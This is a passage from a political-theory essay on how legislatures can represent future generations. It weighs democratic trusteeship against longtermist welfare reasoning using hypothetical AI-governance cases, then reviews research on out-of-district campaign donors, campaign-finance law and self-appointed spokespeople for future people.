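The living also can't work out what future citizens would have said. Thompson doubts anyone can be confident that people far in the future will want national parks, or even need renewable fuels. But they will surely need some way to decide together what they want. Uncertainty about their wishes is therefore a reason to protect their ability to choose, though people often cite it as a reason to ignore them.

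From this he derives a principle of democratic trusteeship, under which the living should act as trustees of the democratic process so that later citizens keep "competent control over their collective decision making". The principle does not make the living trustees of everything that might be good for those citizens.

The word "competent" matters because Thompson allows an earlier majority to constrain a later one if the later one needs the constraint to reach a settled and well-informed judgement. If he wanted every majority to have as much power as possible at every moment, he would have to reject even constraints that later majorities would welcome. A rule that parliament must vote twice, six months apart, before changing the constitution would probably qualify, but a permanent ban on changing the voting system would not, because Thompson wants later citizens to be free to adopt proportional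 representation, more referendums or a parliamentary system.

The principle has two versions. Under the less demanding version, each generation should leave the next at least as much capacity for collective decisions as it has itself. This adapts John Locke's condition that someone who takes land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Under the more demanding version, each generation should give later ones as much control as it can without reducing its own. If today's voters have almost no say over the surveillance software their police use, the less demanding version allows them to leave their successors just as little. Thompson does not choose between the two.

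His approach also avoids the non-identity problem, because whoever lives in a country in 2330 will need a way to govern it.

Thompson also sees promise in a golden rule he finds in John Rawls's later work, under which people treat future generations as they would have wanted past generations to treat them. Rawls applied the rule to savings, but it is easy to apply to machines too. Few people today would want the legislators of 1926 to have handed the school curriculum to a machine that nobody could switch off, even if it taught very well at the time.

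### A trustee of welfare

A trustee could instead ask which decision would make the long-term future go best, a larger job that Thompson avoids. Longtermism, the view that people should give significant moral weight to improving the distant future, offers a standard for judging this. Barrett and Schmidt examine an institutional version, which holds that anyone judging an institution should often give significant weight to its expected long-term effects.

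The usual argument for longtermism appeals to beneficence, a duty to do good that people need not owe to anyone in particular. Because a trustee owes duties to her beneficiaries, longtermism is not a theory of representation. But a trustee could use its standard to make her decisions, and "welfare trustee" here means a trustee who does.

Her brief can conflict with the wishes of living voters. Barrett and Schmidt set out the standard longtermist reply, which they call the stakes-sensitivity argument:

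1. When the stakes are very high, consequences largely outweigh other considerations, such as legitimacy.
2. The stakes are very high when institutions significantly affect the long-term future, because trillions of lives may depend on them.

So we should choose among those institutions largely by their consequences. Barrett and Schmidt call the argument simple and powerful but note that many people find it hard to accept. Some moral theories, for example, hold that a serious harm to one person matters more than any number of smaller harms to others.

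Very small probabilities are another problem. Barrett and Schmidt describe a choice between saving a hundred lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The long shot saves a thousand lives on average, so someone who simply maximizes expected value has to take it. Barrett and Schmidt think institutions can often avoid this problem, because a government usually has a much better chance of changing the outcome than an individual donor.

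A welfare trustee would usually protect democracy too. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that free societies are less likely to lock in contested values and may be better at experimenting and learning. But a welfare trustee would protect democracy largely because it serves people's welfare, while protecting it is the entire job of Thompson's trustee. The two could disagree about a decision that might improve people's lives by taking away their control.

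### Authority that nobody can withdraw

Suppose a legislature in 2027 wants an AI system that can detect and stop engineered pandemics and has the power to close airports and laboratories. The legislature makes the system's authority permanent by law so that a careless future government cannot switch it off, and engineers build the system so that nobody can remove it.

Thompson's trustee should object to the law, however well the system performs. The legislators of 2027 could decide whether to give the system this authority, but those of 2090 could not revoke it. The later legislators would have less control than their predecessors, so the law fails even the less demanding version of Thompson's principle. Delegation that can be reversed would be acceptable. A legislature that lets a central bank set interest rates, for example, can take back the power with an ordinary law.

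The welfare trustee will probably object too, because a mistake in the system's goals would be permanent, but her objection depends on the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system would cut the yearly chance of a pandemic that ends civilization from 0.2% to 0.1%. The chance of getting through a century would then rise from about 81.9% to 90.5%. Let *p* be the chance that the system has disastrous goals, and count a future under such goals as worthless. The system is the better bet if 0.905 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 0.819, or when *p* is below about 9.5%. A trustee who puts *p* at 5% should accept the law, and one who puts it at 15% should refuse.

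She should also consider a system that people can switch off, which would offer most of the same protection and let them correct its mistakes. Making the system permanent helps only if future governments would be more likely to switch off a good system by mistake than a bad one for good reason. There is little basis for assuming that in 2027, so the two trustees would normally agree on this law. However, only the welfare trustee would change her mind if the numbers changed.

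An AI's authority can also become permanent without any law saying so. A government might keep the legal right to take back its benefits system from an AI but have no staff left who know how to run it. Thompson says that citizens' capacity to govern depends on working institutions, and that a democracy's health depends on informal norms as well as written rules. A trustee who followed him would have to ask whether the government could actually take the system back, and might insist that it keep enough trained people to do so.

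### Fixing today's majority values

Suppose a law requires every AI system used in courts, schools and hospitals to follow the moral views of the present majority, and makes it technically impossible to retrain the systems. Both trustees should oppose it. On Thompson's principle, the law is wrong because people in 2090 would live under opinions they could not vote to change. The welfare trustee would worry that the majority is mistaken, as Barrett and Schmidt do when they advise caution about locking in values. If the voters of 1900, nearly all of them men, had been able to lock in their values, they might have permanently excluded women from politics.

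The two trustees disagree when the welfare trustee is very sure that a value is right. Suppose that by 2040 most people believe factory farming is a grave wrong, and someone proposes AI systems that would permanently refuse to help with it. If her standard counts animal suffering, the welfare trustee has a strong reason to support the proposal, because a later majority might bring factory farming back. Thompson's trustee could support an ordinary ban but not a permanent one, since voters can govern themselves competently whether or not they allow factory farming.

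Thompson's trustee has her own reasons to fix some values. She could require AI systems to refuse to falsify an election count, because later voters need honest counts to control anything. The welfare trustee would probably support the same rule but might make an exception if she thought one false result would prevent a catastrophe. Barrett and Schmidt discuss Ross Mittiga's related view that an emergency can make normally illegitimate powers legitimate. They think most theorists would reject extending this view to all efforts to benefit the distant future, and warn that a government that declared a perpetual emergency should alarm longtermists too.

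Some binding commitments help later generations. Brito Vieira and Runciman point out that if every generation could freely refuse its predecessors' debts, governments would find it harder to borrow. An international agreement not to build some dangerous kind of AI would be worth little if each country expected the others to leave after their next elections. A ten-year notice period for leaving would be a reasonable compromise for Thompson's trustee, because it would restrict the next government but leave the final decision to voters.

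### Where Thompson's principle gives no answer

Many disputes about AI have little effect on the democratic process. The outside assessments that the FRONTIER Act would require, for example, weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, which is a question about welfare. Suppose a cautious rule delays cures by five years, a permissive one causes a few more serious accidents, and parliament has the same powers under both. Thompson's principle then gives no reason to prefer either rule. A trustee who followed only that principle would have to leave most of the bill to ordinary politics.

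Thompson's principle is harder to apply to extinction. His trustee would seem to have good reason to prevent it, since there can be no democratic process without citizens. But the principle concerns how much control future citizens will have, and it assumes that they will exist. It doesn't settle how much control they should lose for a better chance of existing. In the pandemic example, a trustee who rejects the permanent system on Thompson's principle may be accepting a higher risk that there will be no voters in 2090. The welfare trustee can at least compare the risk of extinction with the loss of control, although her comparison depends on how accurate her guesses are.

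It is also unclear when AI makes voters less competent. If people in 2090 get all their political information from AI advisers, they might be the best-informed voters in history, or they might repeat whatever their advisers tell them. Thompson requires an "adequately informed" judgement but offers no test for distinguishing the two.

### Paternalism and unlimited discretion

Critics call trustees paternalistic because they decide what is good for people who never asked them to. This is a serious problem for the welfare trustee, who may settle a question that later people would have liked to decide themselves. She can reply that some of their needs are predictable, but those needs don't determine the choice between a richer society run by machines and a poorer one run by people.

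Thompson's trustee can better answer the charge of paternalism, because her job is to make sure that later citizens can decide for themselves. She is still somewhat paternalistic, since she decides which constraints later majorities need. She also assumes that they will want to govern themselves. If voters in 2090 would rather leave everything to a wise machine, she will have protected a power they do not value. But they could still give that power up, whereas people who never inherited it might have no way to get it.

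The other charge is that nobody can stop a trustee who does the job badly. Brito Vieira and Runciman think it only counts as representation if someone can object, even if that is not the person represented. They describe a parent who complains at a school meeting on behalf of a child. If a teacher can reply that the parent is wrong about what the child needs, the child's interests count independently of what the parent says. They call it simple paternalism when nobody can reply. AI companies and campaigners can test each other's claims about future people in the same way.

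Competition of this kind can expose a bad forecast, but it won't protect future people when the rivals share an interest in ignoring them. A company and a trade union might agree on a plan that protects profits and jobs until 2050 and leaves the costs for later, and both could say that future generations would approve.

Formal limits can help restrain trustees. Thompson imagines official trustees who could temporarily stop a law that might seriously damage later citizens' ability to govern themselves, but an independent court would have to review the challenge, much as courts oversee trustees in trust law. His principle is narrow enough to make this review feasible, since judges can usually tell whether a law prevents a later parliament from repealing it. A trustee responsible for future people's welfare would be much harder to restrain, because judges would have far more trouble deciding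 whether a law makes the next ten thousand years go better.

Thompson partly models these trustees on the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could veto laws to protect the common people and answered to nobody while in office. He thinks modern trustees are more likely to have too little power than too much. That seems right for a commission that can only delay a law. It is less reassuring when the trustee is a president who claims to be saving trillions of future lives, because almost any restriction on living people would look small in comparison.

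## Surrogate representation and money from outside the district

A voter in Nebraska who worries about AI may have a member of Congress who never mentions it, while a member from another state has made it his main subject. She cannot vote for him, but she may still feel that he speaks for her. In her 2003 article, Mansbridge named this relationship surrogate representation and defined it as representation "by a representative with whom one has no electoral relationship".

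Lavi explains in *Surrogate representation in a comparative perspective* that Mansbridge saw surrogacy as compensation for people who get little representation at home, because their candidate lost or few of their neighbours share their views. A Republican in central Boston may never help to elect a member of Congress, but Republicans from other states still argue her case in the House. Mansbridge's own example was Barney Frank, a gay congressman from Massachusetts who felt responsible for gay and lesbian people throughout the country.

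Surrogate representation resembles what Burke called virtual representation. In his day Birmingham had no member of Parliament, but members for other trading towns could be expected to look after its interests. American colonists rejected a similar argument from London.

Lavi points out that Mansbridge had single-member American districts in mind. In a proportional system, a voter may have been able to vote for her surrogate but chosen someone else. She might support a large party for its tax policy and still regard a small party's spokesman as her voice on AI. The spokesman adds to the representation she already has, whereas a surrogate for the Republican in Boston makes up for a loss. This difference matters a great deal when money is involved.

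A state government can also act as a surrogate for people who live elsewhere. Bulman-Pozen (2014) argues in *Partisan Federalism* that Americans may identify with states where they do not live because they share the politics of those states' governments. Someone in Texas who wants strict AI rules could see California's SB 53 as a law made partly on her behalf.

### Tests for a whole legislature

In the ordinary model of democracy, which Mansbridge calls promissory representation, candidates make promises and voters remove those who break them. Surrogacy fails by that standard because a voter in Nebraska cannot remove a legislator from another state. Mansbridge therefore judges surrogacy by the legislature as a whole instead of by each voter and legislator.

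Her tests depend on what the legislature is doing. When interests conflict and members must settle the matter by vote, each side should have legislators roughly in proportion to its numbers in the population. If 30% of citizens want to ban a technology, about 30% of legislators, from any districts, should be on their side. When members are working out which policy is wise, exact proportions matter less, but each important perspective needs enough members to explain it properly and make their colleagues take it seriously.

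Most people have no power over their surrogates, but donors can stop giving. Mansbridge recognizes that money gives people power over legislators they can't vote for, and that this power is distributed much less equally than voting power. A donor who supports a dozen candidates across the country may have a dozen surrogates as well as her own representative, while a neighbour who gives nothing has only the representative. This is a clear defect by the proportional test, because people who can afford to give will have their views represented by more legislators than their numbers justify.

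Outside money does better on the second test. Suppose 5% of voters in each of the 435 House districts think AI is the most important issue in politics. They may not elect a single member who shares their priorities. If they pool their money behind a few promising candidates, they may get three or four members who will at least raise the subject. A small group of people who think AI regulation would be a disaster could do the same, and debate in the House might be better for having both. But this argument only supports giving enough to get a perspective heard, and donors usually want to win, so they have no reason to stop there.

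### From the donor to the unborn

A legislator may represent a donor who cares about the people of 2150, because she chose to support him, can tell him what she thinks and can withdraw her money. Any connection between him and those future people depends on the donor's ideals, so representing her does not make him their surrogate.

A legislator can faithfully represent a donor and still fail to represent future people. Suppose two donors hold opposite views about which AI policy people in 2150 would have wanted. Each finds a candidate who agrees, and both candidates keep their word. Both donors have faithful surrogates, but at least one of the candidates is wrong about people in 2150. A legislator's loyalty to a donor is therefore no evidence that the legislator represents the future people the donor cares about.

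Gay men and women in Ohio could tell a newspaper that Frank didn't speak for them. Future people can't object in this way, as Setälä's account of misrepresentation makes clear. Anyone who claims that the donor's ideals match future people's interests therefore has to show that she is right about those interests and explain why her opinion should count as a form of representation.

The word "surrogate" is also a poor fit. A surrogate stands in for, or adds to, a representative the voter already has. The unborn have no electoral relationship with any legislator, so every member of Congress would be equally their surrogate. Proxy representation, in which other people choose someone to act for those who can't act for themselves, describes the situation better. But donors are an odd group to make that choice, since they qualify only by having money and being willing to give it.

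Mansbridge's tests are still somewhat useful for future people. The proportional test leads back to the absurd result that the unborn hold nearly all the votes. The test for deliberation is much easier to meet, because it requires only that some legislators raise a law's long-term effects and argue about them competently. Legislators can do this whether or not they count as anyone's surrogate.

### How much money crosses district lines

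Most of the money that individuals give to members of the House comes from people who cannot vote for them. Canes-Wrone and Miller, in *Out-of-District Contributors and Representation in the US House*, use data that Crespin and Edwards assembled to report that this share rose for the median incumbent from 42% in 1990 to 64% in 2000 and 72% in 2010.

More recent figures are higher. *Competing Principals*, a doctoral dissertation (Amlani 2023), puts the share of House campaign money from outside the district at about 80% in 2020. Its total appears to include more kinds of contributor than the earlier series, so some of the increase may come from the broader count.

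In 2016, Representative Scott Garrett of New Jersey accused his challenger, Josh Gottheimer, of trying to "buy this congressional seat" with outside money. A local newspaper had found that only 20% of Gottheimer's contributions came from inside the district. The political scientist Anne Baker opened her Monkey Cage article, *Members of Congress follow the money, not the voters* (2016), with this dispute and noted that Gottheimer was hardly unusual. By her count, nearly 100 House members raise at least a third of their campaign funds outside their districts in every election cycle. That third is a share of all campaign funds, which for a typical incumbent come about equally from individuals and from political action committees (PACs), through which companies, unions and other groups give.

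Members with safe seats also raise a lot of money, because their parties expect it. Canes-Wrone and Miller obtained a Democratic Party report from July 2020 that listed what each member owed the party in dues and fundraising. The target was $275,000 for ordinary members and $3.8 million for James Clyburn, the third-ranking Democrat. They also interviewed six senior congressional and campaign staff. Several thought that fundraising mattered as much as seniority for getting a good committee seat, and one Republican said a member could avoid it if he was happy to stay on the Veterans' Affairs committee for the rest of his career. Members swap donor lists with colleagues and rent them from other candidates.

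Donors as a group are richer, older, whiter and more male than voters. Canes-Wrone and Miller cite research showing that more than two-thirds of the individual gifts large enough for campaigns to name the donor come from 5% of zip codes. According to the staff members, donors from outside the district tend to be more ideological and to follow national politics, while local donors more often know the member or care about a local issue. A donor who cares mostly about AI closely resembles the out-of-district donors they describe.

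### Whether legislators follow outside donors

None of this shows that donors change anyone's vote. People give to candidates they already agree with, so a member and her donors would hold similar opinions even if she never thought about the donors when voting.

Baker found in a 2016 study that members who got more of their money from outside their districts had voting records further from their districts' views. She placed members on the standard NOMINATE scale, which runs from about −1 (most liberal voting record) to +1 (most conservative), and compared their positions with survey-based scores for their districts. Members in the 90th percentile for outside money were 0.4 to 0.8 points more extreme than members with the least.

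Canes-Wrone and Miller criticize Baker's study on two grounds. First, Baker took the money and the votes from the same two-year Congress, so donors could have been rewarding extreme members rather than making them extreme. Second, a single ideology score may not show how extreme a citizen is. Someone who wants to abolish private health insurance and ban all abortions would score in the middle because the two answers cancel out, although neither view is moderate. The political scientist David Broockman made this point in 2016, arguing that such scores mostly measure how consistently ordinary citizens side with one party.

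*Out-of-State Donors and Surrogate Representation in the US Senate* (2023) finds that senators' legislative behaviour attracts money from other states. It uses senators' staggered six-year terms to study how their conduct in office affects their fundraising.

Canes-Wrone and Miller compared opinions on particular bills instead of using ideology scores. They used national surveys from 2006 to 2016, with between 36,500 and 64,600 respondents each, that asked people how they would have voted on bills before Congress, including bills on trade, taxes, abortion and government surveillance. They used the answers to measure opinion in each member's district and among people nationwide who supported the member's party and had donated to politics in the past year. They compared both with 9,921 votes by 780 House members.

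Donors and constituents can disagree sharply. On the 2011 free trade agreement with South Korea, 65% of people in Virginia Foxx's North Carolina district favoured the liberal position, compared with 35% of Republican donors nationally. The donor and district majorities were on opposite sides in 31% of cases, and in those cases members voted with the donors 81% of the time.

That figure proves little by itself. House members usually vote with their party, and a party's donors usually agree with it, so a member who never thought about donors would still side with them most of the time. Canes-Wrone and Miller therefore estimated the effect of donor opinion while holding constant the member's party, opinion in the district, the opinions of affluent people who had not donated, and the year. Their first main finding was that when support for a position among the party's national donors rose by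 10 percentage points, a member became 8 points more likely to vote for it, compared with 4.5 points for a similar rise in the district.

Separating donors from a party's ordinary supporters is harder, because national donor opinion and the opinion of the party's supporters in a district correlated above 0.9. When the researchers looked only at the 1,479 votes where the two diverged enough to tell them apart, donor opinion still had a significant effect.

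### Safe seats and redrawn districts

The second finding is that members in safe seats followed donors more closely than other members did, and gave less weight to opinion in their own districts. A 10-point rise in donor support made a member 6 points more likely to vote the donors' way in a district evenly balanced between the parties, and 17 points more likely in a very safe one.

Safe districts might simply elect a different sort of politician, so Canes-Wrone and Miller looked at members who kept their seats while their districts changed. They compared the votes of 152 members before and after redistricting, the redrawing of district boundaries after each census, which can turn a close seat into a safe one. Members whose seats became safer moved towards their party's donors and away from opinion in their districts. This is good evidence that safety itself affects how members vote, though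 some members lobby the people who draw the maps, so the changes are not quite random.

The third finding is about outside money. Canes-Wrone and Miller allowed the effect of donor opinion to vary with *s*, the share of a member's individual gifts that came from outside the district at the previous election:

effect of donor opinion = *a* + *b* × *s*

*b* was positive, so members who relied more on outside money followed national donors more closely. A 10-point rise in donor support raised the chance of a vote the donors' way by 6 points for a member who got 10% of her individual gifts from outside her district, and by 9 points for a member who got 90% from outside.

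Two Republicans in competitive seats, Ileana Ros-Lehtinen of Florida and Fred Upton of Michigan, illustrate the pattern. Each faced five votes on which donors and district disagreed. Ros-Lehtinen, who received 63% of her individual contributions from outside her district, sided with the donors four times. Upton, who received 26% from outside his, did so twice.

The redistricting comparison supports the finding about safe seats, not the one about outside money. To test the outside-money finding, Canes-Wrone and Miller used a statistical method that requires a factor that changes how much outside money a member gets but doesn't otherwise affect how closely she follows donors. They chose committee chairmanships. Chairs attract more gifts from individuals, and the researchers found them no more likely than other members of their party to vote in a liberal direction. The effect of outside money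 held up, but it was only about twice its standard error, which barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Chairs may also side with the party's donors because of how they are chosen, even if outside gifts have no effect on them. The staff members said that the best committee posts go to members who raise money and show loyalty to the party. If so, members who already side with those donors may be more likely to become chairs.

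Amlani used redistricting to study outside money directly. When a new map moves a member's past donors into someone else's district, she loses some of her local fundraising base for reasons that have little to do with her votes. Crespin and Edwards had already shown that people change their giving when a new map moves them into or out of a district. Amlani analyzed more than 13 million campaign-finance records from 18 election cycles. Redistricting made members rely more on outside money, and their positions moved closer to those of outside donors and became more responsive to them.

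Amlani's design addresses the question more directly than a comparison of members with different donors, but redistricting replaces some of a member's voters as well as disrupting her fundraising. She may represent the new voters less well simply because she doesn't know them yet. Amlani also inferred ideology from patterns of giving, on a single scale, so Broockman's criticism applies to his study too. He concludes only that outside contributions "may undermine" the representation of voters.

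Together, the studies make it likely that outside donors have some influence on House votes, beyond helping to elect people who agree with them. Relying on outside money seems to increase that influence less than holding a safe seat does. In Canes-Wrone and Miller's estimates, moving from a balanced district to a very safe one at least doubled the influence of donor opinion, even for members who already relied heavily on outside money. Raising the share of outside money from 10% to 90% increased the influence of donor opinion by 55% in a balanced district and only 16% in a safe one.

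It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. Canes-Wrone and Miller measured the opinion of a party's entire donor class, and people who give mainly because of AI, whether they fear the technology or its regulation, are a small part of that class. Their data cover votes on prominent issues, and they warn that the pattern may differ on less prominent ones. A member with no settled view on audits of AI developers might be easier to influence than one who has voted on abortion for twenty years. The data also exclude super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates, and which have been important in races where AI was an issue.

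### McCutcheon and other people's congressmen

US law allows citizens to give to candidates anywhere in the country. The main Supreme Court case is *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014). The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the limits on contributions.

At the time, federal base limits restricted how much a person could give to any one candidate or committee, and aggregate limits capped a person's total giving at $123,200 over two years. Shaun McCutcheon had given $33,088 to 16 federal candidates in the 2012 election cycle and wanted to give $1,776 to each of 12 more. Every gift was within the base limits, but together they would have exceeded the aggregate limit for candidates. The Court struck down the aggregate limits by five votes to four and left the base limits in place.

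McCutcheon argued that if $1,776 is too little to corrupt the sixteenth candidate, it is too little to corrupt the seventeenth. Chief Justice John Roberts, in the main opinion, held that only corruption could justify the limits, and that corruption means exchanging money for official acts. Gratitude towards donors and access for them do not count. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses how different the case was from the better-known *Citizens United* of 2010, which was about whether the government could ban corporations from running election advertisements. McCutcheon was an individual who wanted to give directly to candidates and parties.

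Roberts also appealed to representation, citing Burke and writing that "Constituents have the right to support candidates who share their views and concerns." Briffault, in *Of Constituents and Contributors*, finds this strange because the case was about a man giving to candidates in states and districts where he was not a constituent. In practice, nobody could reach the aggregate limit on gifts to candidates without supporting some from outside their own district, so striking it down mostly helped people who give elsewhere. John Paul Stevens, who had retired from the Court, said the case was about "picking other people's congressmen" (quoted in Pettys 2014). Briffault agrees with Roberts that contributions make politicians responsive, but objects that they make them responsive to contributors, who have become a second constituency with interests of its own.

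One defense of outside donations is that members of Congress make laws for the whole country. If a representative from Ohio casts the deciding vote for an AI bill, people in Oregon will have to obey it too. Briffault notes that outsiders may care about a state or local election even though its winner won't govern them. But a donor to a congressional race in another state is subject to federal law wherever she lives, so on the all-subjected principle she has a claim to some influence over Congress.

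She already has some influence, though, because she votes for a member and two senators. Her claim to influence doesn't explain why she should have more of it than a neighbour who can't afford to give. Alexander's *Money in Political Campaigns and Modern Vote Dilution* compares this inequality with one the Supreme Court ended in the 1960s. In Georgia's old system for statewide primaries, one resident of rural Echols County had as much influence over a nomination as 99 residents of Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta. The Court ruled that votes must count equally, and Alexander argues that the same principle should apply to campaign money.

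The comparison is limited because a vote in Echols County directly outweighed votes in Fulton County, whereas a contribution pays for advertisements and staff, and the candidate still has to persuade people to vote for him. Since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976, the Supreme Court has also refused to let governments restrict some people's political spending just to give others a more equal voice. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on money changing election results, because a member who spends half her working day phoning rich people will hear more about their worries than about anyone else's.

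### State limits and foreign donors

A few states have tried to restrict outside money in state elections. Oregon voters approved a measure against contributions from outside a candidate's district, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 1998. Another appeals court struck down Vermont's limit on out-of-state money in 2004. Alaska's supreme court upheld a similar limit in 1999, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2018, in *Thompson v. Hebdon*. The judges reasoned that the state was at most trying to prevent outsiders from having undue influence, and that after *McCutcheon* this aim could no longer justify the limit. Briffault had already concluded that such limits were almost certainly unconstitutional.

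The law treats foreigners differently, banning them from giving or spending money in American elections unless they are permanent residents. A federal court upheld the ban in *Bluman v. FEC* in 2011, reasoning that foreign citizens are not part of the American political community, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision without a written opinion. Free Speech For People, a group that campaigns for limits on political money, relied on *Bluman* in a brief defending Alaska's law, arguing that people in the other 49 states are not full members of Alaska's political community either.

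This argument is reasonable for the Alaska legislature, which makes laws for Alaska, but much weaker for Congress, where the relevant community is the whole country.

*Bluman* also shows that American law does not follow the all-affected principle. An American AI system could cause a catastrophe that kills people in Kenya and Japan, but people there may not give money to a congressional candidate who promises to prevent it, because the right to give depends on membership. Future Americans would presumably have a better claim than living foreigners, since they will one day be members. But contribution law can't help people who don't exist yet, and it gives an American who donates on their behalf the same rights as one who donates in the hope of a tax cut.

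### Limits, disclosure and matching

Base limits still restrict how much a person can give each federal candidate. For 2025 and 2026 they were $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. Without an aggregate limit, someone could give the full $7,000 to one candidate in each of the 435 House races, about $3 million in total.

Lower limits would reduce how much each person could give a candidate, but they would not change how many people give or where they live. A thousand readers of the same AI newsletter, or a thousand employees of AI companies, can legally give $3.5 million to a single primary campaign. Canes-Wrone and Miller found no significant difference in influence between donors who gave $100 or less and those who gave $1,000 or more, so replacing large outside gifts with small ones might not make members more responsive to their districts.

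Limits on direct gifts may also push money towards super PACs. After *Citizens United*, a federal appeals court held that if independent spending does not corrupt candidates, contributions that pay for it cannot either. Alschuler, Tribe and colleagues (2018) argue in *Why Limits on Contributions to Super PACs Should Survive Citizens United* that governments should still be able to limit these contributions. A candidate can be just as grateful for a $10 million gift to a group that supports her as for one to her own campaign. Courts have mostly not accepted this argument. Maine voters approved a $5,000 cap on such gifts in 2024, but a federal judge blocked it in July 2025, and the cap's defenders appealed. A cap that survived in court would change AI politics more than lower limits on gifts to candidates would, because a handful of very rich people could no longer pay for most of a campaign.

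Disclosure is legally much safer. Campaigns already have to report the name, address and employer of anyone who gives more than $200, which is how reporters could work out that most of Gottheimer's money came from elsewhere. Voters who dislike outside money can then vote against candidates who take it. But the reports don't include donors' reasons, so voters can't tell whether a software engineer in San Francisco gave because she fears AI, hopes to profit from it or simply likes the candidate's views on housing. Super PACs must also name their donors, but a donor may be a non-profit that doesn't name its own. And a committee that starts spending shortly before a primary may not have to report its donors until after the vote.

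Public matching funds could do more for local voters. Briffault thinks governments may constitutionally make public money depend on small gifts from constituents, because this doesn't stop outsiders from giving. New York State has such a programme for its legislature, but there is none for congressional candidates. If Congress created one that matched the first $200 from each resident at six to one, a $200 gift would bring the campaign $1,400. Three such gifts would bring in more than an outsider who gave the maximum of $3,500. Candidates would then have a good reason to meet residents in the district instead of phoning donors in other states.

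Matching would not limit super PACs, though, or make safe seats competitive. Party leaders could still demand large sums from members who want good committee posts. Local donors would remain richer than their neighbours on average, but probably by less than now.

Matching funds would also do nothing directly for future people, because they would make legislators pay more attention to the current residents of their districts. If few voters in a district think about 2090, the change could remove one of the only reasons their representative has to think about it. It would probably help where voters want strict AI laws but their representative depends on distant investors who don't.

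## Self-appointed representatives of people who cannot answer

Legislators who act as surrogates have won an election somewhere, but most groups that claim to speak for future generations have never stood in one. Theorists call these groups self-appointed or informal representatives. There are a great many such representatives, and *Speaking for Others* (Salkin, 2024) counts among them Martin Luther King Jr., Greta Thunberg and a neighbour who speaks up at a school board meeting.

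Suppose a legislative committee holds a hearing in 2027 on a bill that would require companies to show that a powerful AI system is safe before releasing it. Three witnesses each say they speak for people living in 2100. The first is from an AI-safety non-profit that gets nearly all its money from four donors. She supports the bill because she thinks unsafe AI could leave nobody alive in 2100. The second is from a company that builds large AI models. He opposes the bill because he thinks delay would leave people in 2100 without medicines they would otherwise have. The third is a 19-year-old from a youth organisation whose 40,000 members, aged 14 to 25, elect its board every year. She supports the bill and also wants a rule that keeps people in charge of schools and courts.

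Some of the youth organisation's members will still be alive in 2100, when the youngest will be 87. But everyone under 72 that year will have been born after the hearing.

### Saward's representative claim

In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) argues that representation consists only of claims to represent people and the ways others receive those claims. He objects to treating it as a fact that elections produce. A claim has five parts. A maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is related to a referent. When the AI company testifies, its public relations staff are the maker and the company is the subject. The object is a population of patients who need cures, the referent is the actual people of 2100, and the audience is the committee.

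Saward usefully distinguishes the referent of a claim, the real people, from its object, which is a portrait of them. He thinks the portrait is no closer to those people than a Rembrandt self-portrait was to Rembrandt. The three witnesses share a referent but portray it differently. The non-profit portrays future people as possible victims of a catastrophe, the company as patients, and the youth organisation as citizens who want to run their own institutions. Saward adds that claims succeed only if they draw on ideas the audience already has. That is probably why speakers on this subject mention grandchildren so often, although most people alive in 2100 will be more distantly related to the committee's members, or unrelated to them.

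Saward thinks an audience can always "read back" a claim, meaning dispute it or turn it against its maker. A constituent can ask, "who are you to tell me what I want?" In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration, but the result did not support his portrayal.

Saward's account needs changing for future people. In his ordinary cases, at least some of the people portrayed are also in the audience, but at the hearing none of them are, apart from some of the young. A legislator can tell the company that its portrait of future people is implausible, but she can't say that it misrepresents her. Saward also worries that a claim can silence the people it names, because the claimant takes over their voice and makes their absence seem natural. He notes, however, that people can use the identity a claim gives them to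 dissent. People in 2100 could do this too, but only 73 years after the bill.

Saward aims to explain what claimants do and does not try to settle which of them deserve to be believed. All three witnesses have made representative claims, but so would a witness who had no credible basis for speaking for future generations.

### When the audience chooses the spokesman

Andrew Rehfeld proposed a general theory of representation in 2006. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts her as one, whether or not she should be. An ambassador from a dictatorship represents her country at the United Nations because the other members treat her as its representative, even if its citizens never chose her and want her gone.

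Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, applies a similar idea to unelected spokespeople. Someone becomes an informal representative through "audience uptake", which means that an audience treats her as speaking or acting for a group. On this view, nobody can appoint herself, so "self-appointed representative" is a slightly misleading name for someone who has volunteered and been treated as a representative by an audience.

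Salkin's main example is Booker T. Washington's 1895 speech in Atlanta. Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, introduced Washington as a representative of Black Americans, the crowd received him as one, and Presidents Roosevelt and Taft later asked his advice on race relations. Washington told his audience that agitating for social equality was folly. W. E. B. Du Bois, a longtime critic, acknowledged that Washington had become the recognized spokesman of his people, but complained that white Americans were all too willing to grant such modest requests. Decades later, Malcolm X complained more broadly that white people had put many supposed Black spokesmen in that role.

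An audience theory can be applied to future people without technical difficulty, but it becomes too easy to satisfy. If the committee accepts that the non-profit speaks for people in 2100, then the non-profit represents them before that committee. If a committee in the other chamber prefers the company, the company represents the same people there and asks for the opposite. The white audience in Atlanta had an interest in hearing from someone who asked for little, and a legislature that would like to leave its costs to later generations has a similar interest in choosing an undemanding spokesman for them. Unlike Du Bois, who was alive to object, people who will be born in 2080 cannot contest that choice.

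Audiences can also treat people as representatives who never asked to be. *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (Salkin, 2021) describes some representatives who are unwilling and others who don't know they are representatives. The 19-year-old witness could easily become one of these. She might say only that her members are worried about their schools, then see herself presented on the evening news as speaking for future generations.

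An audience theory needs an additional rule for future people, since the audience has all the power over who speaks. A reasonable rule would require a committee to explain in public why it listens to a particular claimant, and to hear from others who describe future people differently.

### Montanaro's test

The political theorist Laura Montanaro sets a higher standard for when a self-appointed representative is also a democratic one. She argues that the people affected by a decision must be able to authorize the representative and hold him to account, even though they never vote. They can give their support by joining a movement or attending its marches, and withdraw it by criticizing its leaders in public or leaving for a rival. King held no office, and he spoke for many more people than the congregation and activists who had encouraged him to lead. But the Montgomery bus boycott depended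 on Black residents, who could choose to keep walking to work or go back to the buses.

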